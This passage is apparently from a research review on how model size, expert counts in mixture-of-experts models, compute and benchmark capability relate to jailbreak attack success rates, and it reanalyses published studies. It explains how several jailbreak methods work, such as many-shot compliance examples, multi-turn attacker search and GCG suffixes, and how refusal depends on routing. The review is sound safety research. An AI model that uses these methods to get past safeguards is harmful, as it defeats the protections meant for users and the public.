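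Pal ran the open models below 8 billion parameters on a free cloud GPU, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The larger models ran on commercial services, which may add their own filters. The small Qwen and Llama models chose tokens partly at random, Phi-3.5-mini always chose the most likely token, and the commercial services used their default settings. The Llama comparison also mixes two generations, since the small models are from Llama 3.2 and the large one is from Llama 3.1.

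In both families, the ASR dropped most between the second and third sizes, which is also where the tests switched from local to hosted models. In the last column of the table, which subtracts unclear replies, the two local Qwen models are level at about 39%, even though one has 14 times the parameters of the other. The entire remaining fall, to 11.2%, is between a compressed local model and a hosted one, which makes the overlap between size and hosting more worrying. The subtraction is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the judge wrongly counted every unclear reply as a success. Earlier research suggests that 4-bit compression usually changes refusals only slightly, so compression alone probably does not explain the drop of nearly 28 points. Pal did not run the same model both locally and hosted, which would have settled the matter.

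Pal suggests several reasons why these results differ from *HarmBench*, including that most of the small models were below the 7 billion parameters at which that study started. But this cannot explain the Qwen results, because the largest drop was between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range in which *HarmBench* found no trend. That leaves the differences in how the models were run and in the attacks. Pal used fixed templates, whereas many of the *HarmBench* attacks search for a text that works.

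### Families in which larger models did worse

Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, found the opposite trend with an attack based on contrasts. The attack asks a harmless question about the opposite of the harmful goal and relies on the model to reason from one to the other. Within families, the larger versions had ASRs about 12, 8 and 10 points higher on average on three sets of harmful requests. The researchers attribute this to the larger models' better reasoning and instruction following.

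Their scoring was fairly strict, since both GPT-4 and a human had to label a reply as harmful. But each set contained only 50 requests, so a 10-point rise for one model means five more successes. Four of the pairs compare sizes within the open families Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. The researchers also count GPT-4o as a larger version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4o is newer and OpenAI has not published its size, so the averages partly reflect a comparison that may have little to do with size.

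#### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier result in the same direction. The attack uses a long prompt full of invented examples of compliance. It became practical when developers extended the amount of text a model could process at once. On several tasks, it failed against Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

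The researchers measured the probability that a model would give a harmful reply, which can reveal a trend even while the attack rarely succeeds. They fitted

−log P(harmful reply) = C × n^−α + K

where n is the number of examples and C, α and K are constants. The left side falls as a harmful reply becomes more likely. The exponent α shows how quickly the model learns from the examples. If K is zero and α is 0.25, for instance, 16 times as many examples halve the left side, while with α at 0.5 they cut it to a quarter.

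Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to have higher exponents, so the attack needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of success. Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, produced the same kind of curve, and on many tasks larger models learned faster from examples. The attack therefore probably exploits a general ability to learn from a prompt, which improves with size. Ordinary safety training made a harmful reply less likely when the prompt had few examples but did not reduce the exponent, so an attacker could still succeed by adding more examples.

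#### Gemma 3 and new harmful prompts

Larger models can also give more unsafe replies even without an elaborate attack. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,768 new harmful prompts, generated partly from records of real AI incidents. Google's Gemma 3 gave unsafe replies to 6.2% of the prompts at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. On an older, fixed set of tests, the smallest and largest versions differed by only 1.1 points. Most models score so well on those tests that any difference between them is likely to be small.

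When Deniz and colleagues read replies to a separate set of harmful prompts, they noticed that the 27-billion-parameter model often opened with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full, while the smallest model was more likely to refuse outright.

Size did not have this effect in every family. On the same prompts, the five Qwen3.5 models had unsafe rates between 0.9% and 1.4%, with no trend from 4 to 122 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss improved with size, from 2.9% at 20 billion parameters to 0.6% at 120 billion. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest unsafe rate of any model, at 48.3%. The rate was lower for the 8-billion-parameter Llama but did not keep falling in the 3- and 1-billion versions.

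#### Peaks in the middle

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, attacked more sizes per family and often found the highest ASR at a middle size. They improved a fixed set of jailbreak prompts for each open model using that model's internal calculations. For Qwen2.5, the ASR fell from 38.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to a low of 19.8% at 1.5 billion, rose to a peak of 71.6% at 14 billion, then fell to 26.4% at 32 billion. Qwen3.5 peaked at 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 12 billion. For Llama, the ASR rose steadily from 31.4% at 1 billion to 65.0% at 11 billion, the largest size tested.

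The Qwen2.5 peak may partly reflect how the researchers developed the attack. They used the 14-billion-parameter version to compare their method with others, so they may have ended up with settings that suited it. Their starting prompts worked slightly less well on that model (16.4%) than on the 7-billion-parameter one (18.8%), and the peak appeared only after the improvement step.

Wu and colleagues also refined attacks against Qwen2.5 14B alone and then tried them on other models, which changed how the sizes ranked. Among the Llama models, the smallest became the easiest to attack and the largest the hardest. Among the other Qwen2.5 models, the 32-billion-parameter version went from the second hardest to the easiest. The models, starting prompts and judge were the same, so the trend with size depended on which model the attacks were refined against.

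Gemma 3 was more consistent. The table gives its results from both studies. Only the pattern across sizes can be compared between rows, not the rates.

| Test | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts (Deniz and colleagues) | 6.2% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 14.5% |
| Starting jailbreak prompts (Wu and colleagues) | 6.4% | 16.8% | 22.4% | 12.2% |
| Attacks improved on the target itself | 24.4% | 46.0% | 65.4% | 37.4% |
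| Attacks improved on Qwen2.5 14B | 27.5% | 28.6% | 36.7% | 33.5% |

In every row the smallest model is the safest and the 12-billion-parameter model the least safe. Results partly differed for a second set of attacks that were improved on Qwen2.5 14B. Against these, the 4-billion-parameter model was slightly safer than the smallest, and the least safe was the 9-billion-parameter model, a size that only Wu and colleagues tested. Both groups tested the same released models, so repeating the tests does not rule out chance in training, and the least safe size might change if Google retrained the family.

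### Why the direction might depend on the attack

One account of these conflicting results combines the two opposing expectations about size: larger models are better at recognising a harmful request, but also at carrying out the instructions that an attack relies on. As a simplification, suppose that an attack succeeds only if the model fails to refuse and is also able to do what the attack asks. Then

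ASR = (1 − r) × c

where r is the chance that the model refuses and c is the chance that it can carry out the task if it tries. If both rise with size, the ASR can go either way. It can also peak in the middle, as these invented numbers show:

| Model | Chance of refusing (r) | Chance of being able to comply (c) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| Large | 80% | 95% | 19% |

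The medium model is capable enough to follow the attack but not to recognize it as an attack. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own peaks, though they did not test it.

This account can fit almost any trend after the fact, so it should be tested on whether it predicts how different attacks will fare as models grow. If it is right, attacks that only disguise a request should work less well on larger models, while attacks that depend on a model's ability to reason, decode or learn from examples should weaken less or become more effective.

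#### Results that fit

Many-shot jailbreaking fits best, because the researchers measured the relevant ability separately and found that it also improved with size on harmless tasks. The results for Pal's templates and the attack used by Sachdeva and colleagues also fit. The templates require little reasoning and worked much less well on Llama 3.1 70B than on small Llama models. The attack used by Sachdeva and colleagues requires more reasoning and worked better on the larger models.

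*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tests several kinds of attack on the same two Llama models, with 50 prompts of each kind. When the prompts presented a harmful request as hypothetical or fictional, the ASR was 82% for Llama 3.2 3B and 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they disguised it with a code or unusual spelling, the ASR was 60% for both. These results would fit the larger model being better at recognizing harmful intent but also better at decoding disguised requests. However, the two models come from different generations, and there was almost no overall difference between them when scored with a simpler judge, which missed many of the larger model's refusals.

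Sachdeva and colleagues tried two other attacks that depend on reasoning. One gives the model clues to a request without stating it, and the other exploits how the model handles faulty arguments. Neither succeeded even once against Llama 3.1 8B, but their success rates against GPT-4o reached 76% and 90% on one set of requests. GPT-4o is more capable, but it also comes from a different developer and had different safety training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one within a model family.

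#### Results that do not fit

The results from Deniz and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with this account. The researchers told a model to write short, direct prompts with no role-play or hypothetical framing, then altered the surface of about half of them. Following such prompts takes little special ability, so larger models should have resisted them better, but larger Gemma 3 models resisted them less. Because every family received the same kinds of prompts, the type of attack cannot explain why resistance fell with size in Gemma 3, rose in gpt-oss and stayed level in Qwen3.5.

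Gemma 3 also kept roughly the same pattern under attacks as different as direct requests and attacks refined against the model itself. If the attack determined the trend, the pattern should have changed from one to the other. A feature of the family, such as how Google trained each size, is a more natural explanation.

GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to a request. These strings are mostly meaningless, so a larger model should have no advantage in following them, yet the effect of size varies as much under GCG as under other attacks. Howe and colleagues found that GCG's success rate fell with each increase in size among Qwen2.5 chat models. Pal cites a 2026 analysis of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on a larger model's outputs, in which GCG's success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

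The results for Qwen2.5 conflict even when the attacks look similar. Howe and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used the target model's internal calculations to improve their attacks. Between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, Howe and colleagues found a steady fall, while Wu and colleagues found an uneven rise. The two groups used different harmful requests, judges and search methods, and any of these could explain the conflict.

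The type of attack seems to matter in some cases, especially many-shot jailbreaking, but it does not reliably predict whether larger models will do better or worse. Model families differ on identical prompts, which suggests that training choices can matter more than the type of attack.

### When a weak model looks safe

The second factor in the formula, c, complicates measurement. If the judge looks for useful harmful content, a small model that understands an attack can still score well for resistance, because it may not know enough to help. The same attack would start to work if the developer made the model more capable without improving its safety training.

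In one example from Deniz and colleagues, a prompt asked Gemma 3 models how to word a social media post so that moderators would not remove it. The 27-billion-parameter model listed techniques with sample wording and explained why they would get past automated filters. The 1-billion-parameter model also answered, but its advice was so general that the judge labelled it safe. Another prompt asked how to manipulate a colleague, and the small model clearly refused while the large one complied.

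The small model's limited knowledge could therefore explain part of its low unsafe rate. In the same study, it correctly answered only 46% of the factual questions it attempted, compared with 74% for the 4-billion-parameter version and 86% for the largest. But the judge labelled both refusals and answers that happened to be harmless as "safe", so the published rates do not separate the effect of knowledge from that of refusal. Knowledge is also unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the 27-billion-parameter model had slightly more knowledge than the 12-billion one but was no less safe.

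The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In Pal's study, 31.1% of the smallest Qwen model's replies to jailbreaks were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with 1.4% for the largest. The smallest model's ASR was 70.8%, which together with the 31.1% exceeds 100%, so the judge must have counted at least some of the unclear replies as successes. A small model can look more dangerous than it is if its confused replies contain fragments of harmful text, or safer if its replies are vague but fluent.

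Researchers have two main ways to limit the problem. They can count attempts to comply, whether or not the answer is competent, as HarmBench does for most requests. Or they can record failures of understanding separately. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* has a separate label for replies in which the model did not understand or could not decode the request. But its ASR counts both these replies and refusals as failed attacks, so a model that cannot read a code scores the same as one that reads it and refuses.

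The better choice depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to release a small model may care most about the harm it could do, and then its incompetence is a real protection. But to predict how a larger version will behave, they need to know whether the small one refused, because a low ASR caused by incompetence would lead them to overestimate the larger model's resistance.

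## Total and active parameters in mixture-of-experts models

Most of the models compared so far are dense. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the total parameter count can be more than 30 times the active count, and a developer can change one without changing the other. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 among the widely used MoE models. Anyone predicting such a model's jailbreak resistance from its size has to decide which count to use. Young's study of ten open-weight models, nine of them MoE, makes it possible to try both.

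### Ten models under one attack

Young tested every model on the same 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench. Sixty concern illegal activities, and the rest are split evenly between misinformation, hate speech, violence and privacy. The attack, TEMPEST, uses a second language model to hold several conversations with the target in parallel. The attacking model changes its approach after a refusal, and the program drops unpromising conversations. A judge model scored the replies for harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

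The last column of the table shows how many messages the attack sent to the target for each request, on average.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | ASR | Messages per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (dense) | Google | 12 billion | 12 billion | 100% | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 675 billion | 41 billion | 100% | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu AI | 357 billion | 32 billion | 99% | 24 |
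| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 99% | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1,000 billion | 32 billion | 97% | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | Deep Cogito | 671 billion | 37 billion | 96% | 33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 78% | 80 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 73% | 80 |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 230 billion | 10 billion | 55% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1,000 billion | 32 billion | 42% | 28 |

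Six models have ASRs so close to 100% that the metric barely separates them, although the attack needed over 20 times as many messages for some of them as for others. Among the resistant models, the search sent the GPT-OSS models about 80 messages per request and Kimi K2 Thinking only 28, possibly because the search stops conversations that make no progress. A longer search might have raised Kimi K2 Thinking's ASR.

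DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the judge and one of the targets. As a check, Young had Llama Guard 3 label a sample of 500 conversations. The two models' labels matched for 78.8% of them, and in 74 of the 106 mismatches only DeepSeek V3.1 labeled the reply harmful, so the true rates of harmful replies are probably somewhat lower. Young also accessed the models through a cloud service, whose provider may have added its own filters. These problems could shift individual results but are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 97% to 42%.

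### Recalculating the correlations

Young concludes that size does not predict resistance, citing a correlation of −0.12 between total parameters and ASR. Young also describes a plot of active parameters as showing no relationship. Recalculating from the published table gives different figures, which do not appear in Young's paper.

The ordinary correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

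where x is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count in billions, y is the ASR in percent, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The logarithm keeps the trillion-parameter models from dominating the result. To take one model as an example, GPT-OSS 20B has 3.6 billion active parameters, so x is 0.56, which is 0.68 below the average of the nine models other than Kimi K2 Thinking. Its ASR is 10.6 points below their average of 88.6%. Multiplying the two differences gives about +7, its contribution to the top of the fraction. The full sums are:

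| Count | Models | Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) | Σ(x − x̄)² | Σ(y − ȳ)² | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Nine, without Kimi K2 Thinking | 21.9 | 3.89 | 2,086 | +0.24 |
| Active | Nine, without Kimi K2 Thinking | 36.9 | 1.33 | 2,086 | +0.70 |
| Total | All ten | −6.6 | 4.31 | 4,037 | −0.05 |
| Active | All ten | 25.5 | 1.40 | 4,037 | +0.34 |

Across the nine models, those with fewer active parameters tended to be more resistant to jailbreaks, and the relationship looks fairly strong. Total parameter count had little relationship to resistance.

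The paper reports a correlation of −0.12 twice, and neither instance matches its table. A figure caption gives it as the ordinary correlation for the nine models, but the value calculated from the table is +0.24 with logarithms and +0.49 without. The text gives it as Spearman's rank correlation for all ten models, but the value from the table is about −0.08. The error makes little difference to Young's conclusion about total parameters, since all but one of these correlations are weak. It matters more for active parameters, where the nine models do show a pattern.

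### Why active parameters are still not a predictor

If active parameters had no bearing on attack success rate, nine independent models would show a correlation of 0.70 or stronger, in either direction, about 4% of the time. But these nine are not independent, and the result depends on very few of them. Adding Kimi K2 Thinking cuts the correlation to +0.34, and chance would produce one at least that strong about a third of the time.

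The pattern comes from the two GPT-OSS models and MiniMax M2, which have few active parameters. Among the other six models, the correlation is −0.37, in the opposite direction, but it means little because their ASRs all lie between 96% and 100%. Counting messages instead of successes avoids this crowding near the maximum, but the result still depends on the same three models. Across all nine models, the correlation between active parameters and the number of messages (both as logarithms) is −0.60, so models with fewer active parameters took more messages to attack. Among the six, it is +0.22.

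OpenAI and MiniMax may simply have trained their models to refuse more reliably. The only other model with few active parameters is Google's Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion, close to MiniMax M2's 10 billion. The attack succeeded on every request to Gemma.

Reasoning is another possible explanation, because writing out a chain of reasoning before answering may help a model notice what a request is really for. Young's table labels only Kimi K2 Thinking and Cogito 2.1 as reasoning models, but *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) points out that GPT-OSS 20B is one too. Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Cogito 2.1 had an ASR of 96%. When Marbut and colleagues made GPT-OSS 20B skip its reasoning, it still complied with only 10% of plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, though plain requests are a much easier test than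 TEMPEST.

The two GPT-OSS models come from one developer, which removes one confounder. The larger has 5.6 times the total parameters of the smaller but only 1.4 times the active parameters, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of total parameters. Their ASRs were 73% and 78%. With 100 requests per model, the 5-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 1,200 requests per model. However, Deniz and colleagues, who used 1,768 prompts and no elaborate attack, found the larger model safer.

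Other tests of MoE models do not agree on a direction:

- Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, attacked two models with three published jailbreak methods. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters, gave harmless replies to between 10% and 47% of the attacks. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 3 billion active and 30 billion total, managed only 4% to 9%. The smaller model did better, but it is also far less capable (38% on a general knowledge test, against 74%) and may often have failed to follow the attack.
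- Meng and colleagues tested two Qwen models that both have about 3 billion active parameters. Qwen1.5-MoE, with 14.3 billion total parameters, had an ASR of 66.4% on 720 jailbreak prompts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 35 billion, had 31.9%. The extra total parameters might have helped, but Qwen3.5 is also a much later generation.
- Pal's comparison of Mixtral 8x7B with a dense Llama model that has far more active parameters went against the pattern in Young's data, since Mixtral was the easier to jailbreak.

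### Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

In Young's study, the similar models with the widest gap in ASR are Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (97%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (42%). Young treats them as one model, with the same parameters and training data, run with reasoning off or on, and concludes that reasoning lowered the ASR by 55 percentage points.

Moonshot's documents describe the chat and Thinking versions of Kimi K2 as two separately trained models. The model card, *Kimi K2 Base*, calls the chat version a "reflex-grade model without long thinking", so it has no long reasoning to switch on. Moonshot also publishes the two versions as separate downloads. According to the K2 Thinking announcement on the website of Kimi, Moonshot's chat service, the company trained K2 Thinking's experts during post-training to work with their parameters compressed to 4 bits. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, quotes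 Moonshot as saying it built the new model "starting with Kimi K2", released four months earlier.

The two models therefore share an architecture and, it seems, most of their pretraining, but they differ in reasoning, post-training and numerical precision. Any of these could have contributed to the 55-point difference. Reasoning also does not help consistently when a single model can run with or without it. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares four models with reasoning off and on, and the change in ASR ranged from a fall of 25.5 points to a rise of 21.8.

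It is also unclear how much of the change came from safety training. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes post-training that already included simulated jailbreaks, in which one model rewrote harmful requests to get past the target's refusals and a judge recorded whether each attempt had worked. Kimi K2 still failed on 97 of Young's 100 requests. Moonshot's announcement of the Thinking version discusses reasoning, coding, search and writing but does not mention safety.

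The two models have the same total and active parameter counts, yet their ASRs are almost as far apart as any two in the study. Neither count can therefore explain Kimi K2 Thinking's lower ASR, whichever of these changes was responsible. GLM-4.6, which also has 32 billion active parameters, had an ASR of 99%.

### How a router chooses experts

The internal workings of MoE models suggest why the counts might be poor guides. A typical layer processes each token in three steps:

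1. An attention stage brings in information from earlier in the text.
2. The router scores every expert for this token, turns the scores into probabilities, and selects the few experts with the highest ones.
3. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs.

In the notation of Marbut and colleagues, slightly simplified, the experts' combined output is

y = Σ pₑ × Eₑ(x)

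where x is the token's internal representation, Eₑ(x) is the output of expert e, pₑ is the probability the router gave that expert, and the sum covers only the selected experts. Each layer has its own router and its own experts, so a token may take a different route from the one before it.

The three models Marbut and colleagues studied differ widely in design. The fourth column gives the number of different groups of experts a router could select in one layer. The last column gives the share of 100 plain harmful requests that each model answered, with no attack and no added safety instructions.

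| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Possible groups | Total parameters | Active parameters | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 4 | 35,960 | 20.3 billion | 3.6 billion | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 28 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 46% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 64% |

GPT-OSS 20B is in the middle on both parameter counts but refused far more often than the other two.

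### Where refusal sits

If a few experts handled all harmful requests, a model's resistance would depend on those experts and hardly at all on the size of the rest. To see whether this happens, Marbut and colleagues compared how the three models routed 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They first looked only at the top-ranked expert for each token. In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, most experts ranked first equally often for both kinds of prompt, while a small number did so much more often for one kind. In Mixtral, the differences were spread more widely across experts, perhaps because eight experts per layer are too few to specialise.

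The researchers summarised this with entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They then repeated the calculation with all the experts selected for each token. These are the results without added safety instructions:

| Model | Entropy, top expert only | Entropy, all selected experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.42 | 2.20 |
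| OLMoE 1B-7B | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.17 | 3.15 |

Much of the apparent concentration in GPT-OSS and OLMoE comes from looking at only one expert. In GPT-OSS, the top expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so ignoring the other three leaves out most of the experts' combined output. The four together receive 15% of the router's probability, slightly more than the 12.5% they would receive if it were spread evenly across all experts.

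An expert that often receives harmful prompts is not necessarily the one that produces the refusal. Marbut and colleagues found that a single expert chosen from any layer had on average 78% as much influence on refusal as a layer's complete output. The figure fell to 54% when they chose only from the layer with the greatest overall influence. Experts that received far more harmful than harmless prompts, or the reverse, were better candidates for influencing refusal than randomly chosen experts in GPT-OSS, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. One possible reason is that some experts detect harmful requests and others produce the refusal.

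Part of the refusal behaviour lies outside the experts, in what the attention stage adds to a layer's output and what earlier layers pass on. This part seems to matter more when a developer puts safety instructions before the conversation. With such instructions, the experts' share of influence in the most influential layer fell from an average of 76% to under half. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold refusal habits learned in training, while attention applies the instructions in the prompt, though they did not test attention separately.

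Liang and colleagues paired harmful requests that a model refused with reworded versions that jailbroke it, and looked for experts that were more active for the successful versions. In OLMoE, between 86% and 96% of the experts they identified were in the first four of 16 layers. Marbut and colleagues instead found that the most influential layer in OLMoE was in the middle of the model, but the two groups measured different things. An early layer may respond to a jailbreak's unusual wording well before a later layer determines whether the model refuses.

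### Changing resistance without changing size

Liang and colleagues then retrained only the experts they had picked out, about 10% to 15% of those in each layer, and adjusted the router so that jailbreaks followed the same routes as plain harmful requests. This left the total and active parameter counts unchanged. After training on all three jailbreak methods, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless replies to 98% to 100% of the attacks, up from at most 47% on any method before.

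The improvement carried over only partly to other attacks. A Qwen model trained against one attack method responded harmlessly to only 18% of attacks that used another. An extended version of the training raised the rate of harmless responses from 20% to about 50% against an attacker that adapts over several turns, but it also raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 5% to 24%. The experiment shows that resistance can change substantially without a change in model size, although the training does not make a model secure.

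Models given ordinary safety training, which updates all of their parameters, resisted the same jailbreaks almost as well as models trained expert by expert. But some of the gain came from the router, which had learned to send jailbreaks to experts that were already safe. When the researchers made the ordinarily trained OLMoE use its original routes, its rate of harmless replies fell from about 100% to between 54% and 61%. The model trained expert by expert stayed at 94% or above. Two models of the same size can therefore score nearly the same on a jailbreak test even though one depends much more on the router's choices.

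### Shared experts

Many recent MoE models include shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. DeepSeek's team introduced them to hold knowledge that many experts would otherwise learn separately. They matter for safety because a jailbreak that changes a token's routing cannot make the token bypass them. Meng and colleagues list the DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 families among those that use shared experts.

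Meng and colleagues searched four mixture-of-experts models with shared experts for neurons that reacted much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. The proportion of these neurons in the shared experts was 0.63 to 0.89 times the proportion in the other experts, but the neurons in the shared experts are used for every token.

The researchers then gave the shared experts extra safety training, using small add-ons of no more than 0.25% of each model's parameters. The ASR with plain harmful requests fell sharply in some models, most of all in DeepSeekMoE-16B, where it went from 61.3% to 8.5%. Jailbreaks were harder to stop:

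| Model | Total parameters | Jailbreak ASR before | Jailbreak ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 16.4 billion | 70.1% | 46.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 billion | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 31.9% | 24.0% |

A shared expert alone does not protect a model from jailbreaks. DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 all belong to families on Meng and colleagues' list, and each had an attack success rate of at least 97% in Young's tests. The shared expert's training probably matters more than its presence.

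The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model includes experts that a given harmful request may never reach. The active count indicates how much computation is spent on each token, but not which experts are used or what they learned about refusing. Both counts also combine the parameters of attention layers, shared experts and routed experts, which seem to affect refusal differently.

### A comparison that would separate the two counts

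Either the total or the active parameter count could still have its own effect on jailbreak resistance. To find out, researchers would need to train a set of MoE models with the same data and post-training, varying total and active parameters separately. They can raise the total by adding experts while the router keeps selecting the same number, and raise the active count by having the router select more of the existing experts.

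Training compute complicates the second change, because a model with more active parameters needs either more compute or fewer tokens. Testing both versions would help to separate the effects, as in this invented example:

| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Training tokens | What differs from model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 8 | 1 trillion | |
| B | 256 | 8 | 1 trillion | More total parameters |
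| C | 64 | 16 | 1 trillion | More active parameters and more compute |
| D | 64 | 16 | Fewer, to match A's compute | More active parameters and less data |

A difference in jailbreak resistance between A and B would be due to total parameters. If C and D both resisted jailbreaks better than A, active parameters would be the likely reason. If only C did, the extra compute could explain it.

For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot trained small models much like A and B, keeping eight selected experts and one shared expert while varying the total number. Moonshot measured only how well these models predicted text. More experts gave better predictions for the same compute, and a model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with 384 to reach the same accuracy. Model B would therefore probably be more capable than A, so a jailbreak test would have to record whether each model refused the request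 or tried and failed to carry it out.

Each design would also need several training runs, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, so that chance differences between runs are not mistaken for an effect of size. Ordinary safety training can work partly through the router, so the comparison would be worth repeating with a second training method. The attack should also be weak enough to leave most ASRs well below 100%. TEMPEST's ASRs on six of Young's ten models were so close to 100% that any effect of size among those models would have been hard to see.

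## Training compute and general capability as predictors

Parameter counts don't reflect how long a developer trained a model. Training compute, roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens, reflects both model size and length of training, so it might predict jailbreak resistance where parameter counts don't. Few researchers have tested this. Most use a model's score on a test of knowledge or reasoning instead, and their results range from a very close relationship between score and resistance to almost none.

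### Direct tests of compute

The Pythia experiments by Howe and colleagues can't separate the effect of compute from that of size, because every model was trained on the same number of tokens. Separating them requires comparing models with different token counts, and those models usually come from different developers or generations, so their safety training differs too. Researchers can't easily correct for this difference because developers rarely disclose how much compute they spend on safety tuning, as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) points out.

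Some papers relate resistance to compute other than training compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the computation an attacker uses. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured the computation that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models use while answering. It combined 60 forbidden prompts with 35 known jailbreaks and, for each prompt, averaged the scores of the worst tenth of replies. The scores improved almost steadily as the models reasoned for longer. But a developer can let a model reason for longer without retraining it, so this result does not show whether more training compute makes a model harder to jailbreak.

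*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) correlated the safety scores of common chat models with training compute and with a single capability score that accounts for around 70% of the models' performance across many benchmarks. The aim was to check whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, since developers could then present ordinary progress as safety progress. Jailbreak tests had fairly low correlations with capability, unlike older robustness tests built from fixed sets of misleading sentences. This is an early result on models from 2024 or before, and it pools models from different developers, so differences in safety training could have hidden an effect.

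### What a benchmark score can stand in for

Three benchmarks recur in this research. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Scores are available for almost every model, including ones whose size and training data are secret.

Using a capability score in place of training compute assumes that more compute reliably raises the score, and that nothing else that raises it also affects jailbreak resistance. Neither assumption is safe. Better data, training on a larger model's outputs and post-training for reasoning can all raise a score without much extra pretraining, and some of them may change how a model handles harmful requests.

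For two small models, general capability correctly predicts which is more resistant to jailbreaks, but training compute does not. Microsoft trained Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.2 3B on 9 trillion tokens, using about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. According to *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Phi-3 Mini is both more capable and more resistant, with an average ASR of 33.0% compared with 39.3% for Llama 3.2 3B.

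A correlation with capability also leaves a lot of room for different correlations with compute. If a is the correlation between compute and capability, and b the correlation between capability and ASR, then the correlation between compute and ASR must lie in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose the correlation between compute and capability is 0.8. If capability accounts for 83% of the variation in attack success rate (ASR), the correlation between capability and ASR is −0.91, and the correlation between compute and ASR must lie between −0.98 and −0.48. If capability accounts for only 9.7%, its correlation with ASR is −0.31, and the correlation between compute and ASR can be anywhere from −0.82 to +0.32. A weak result for capability therefore does not show that compute is a weak predictor.

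### Size, tokens and test scores in small models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* compares parameters, training tokens and MMLU scores on the same models. The first version, from 2025, covered 63 models. The current version covers 59, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 70 harmful requests, both plain and under eleven kinds of jailbreak, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each measure and the attack success rate (ASR). They corrected for testing many correlations, which makes chance findings less likely.

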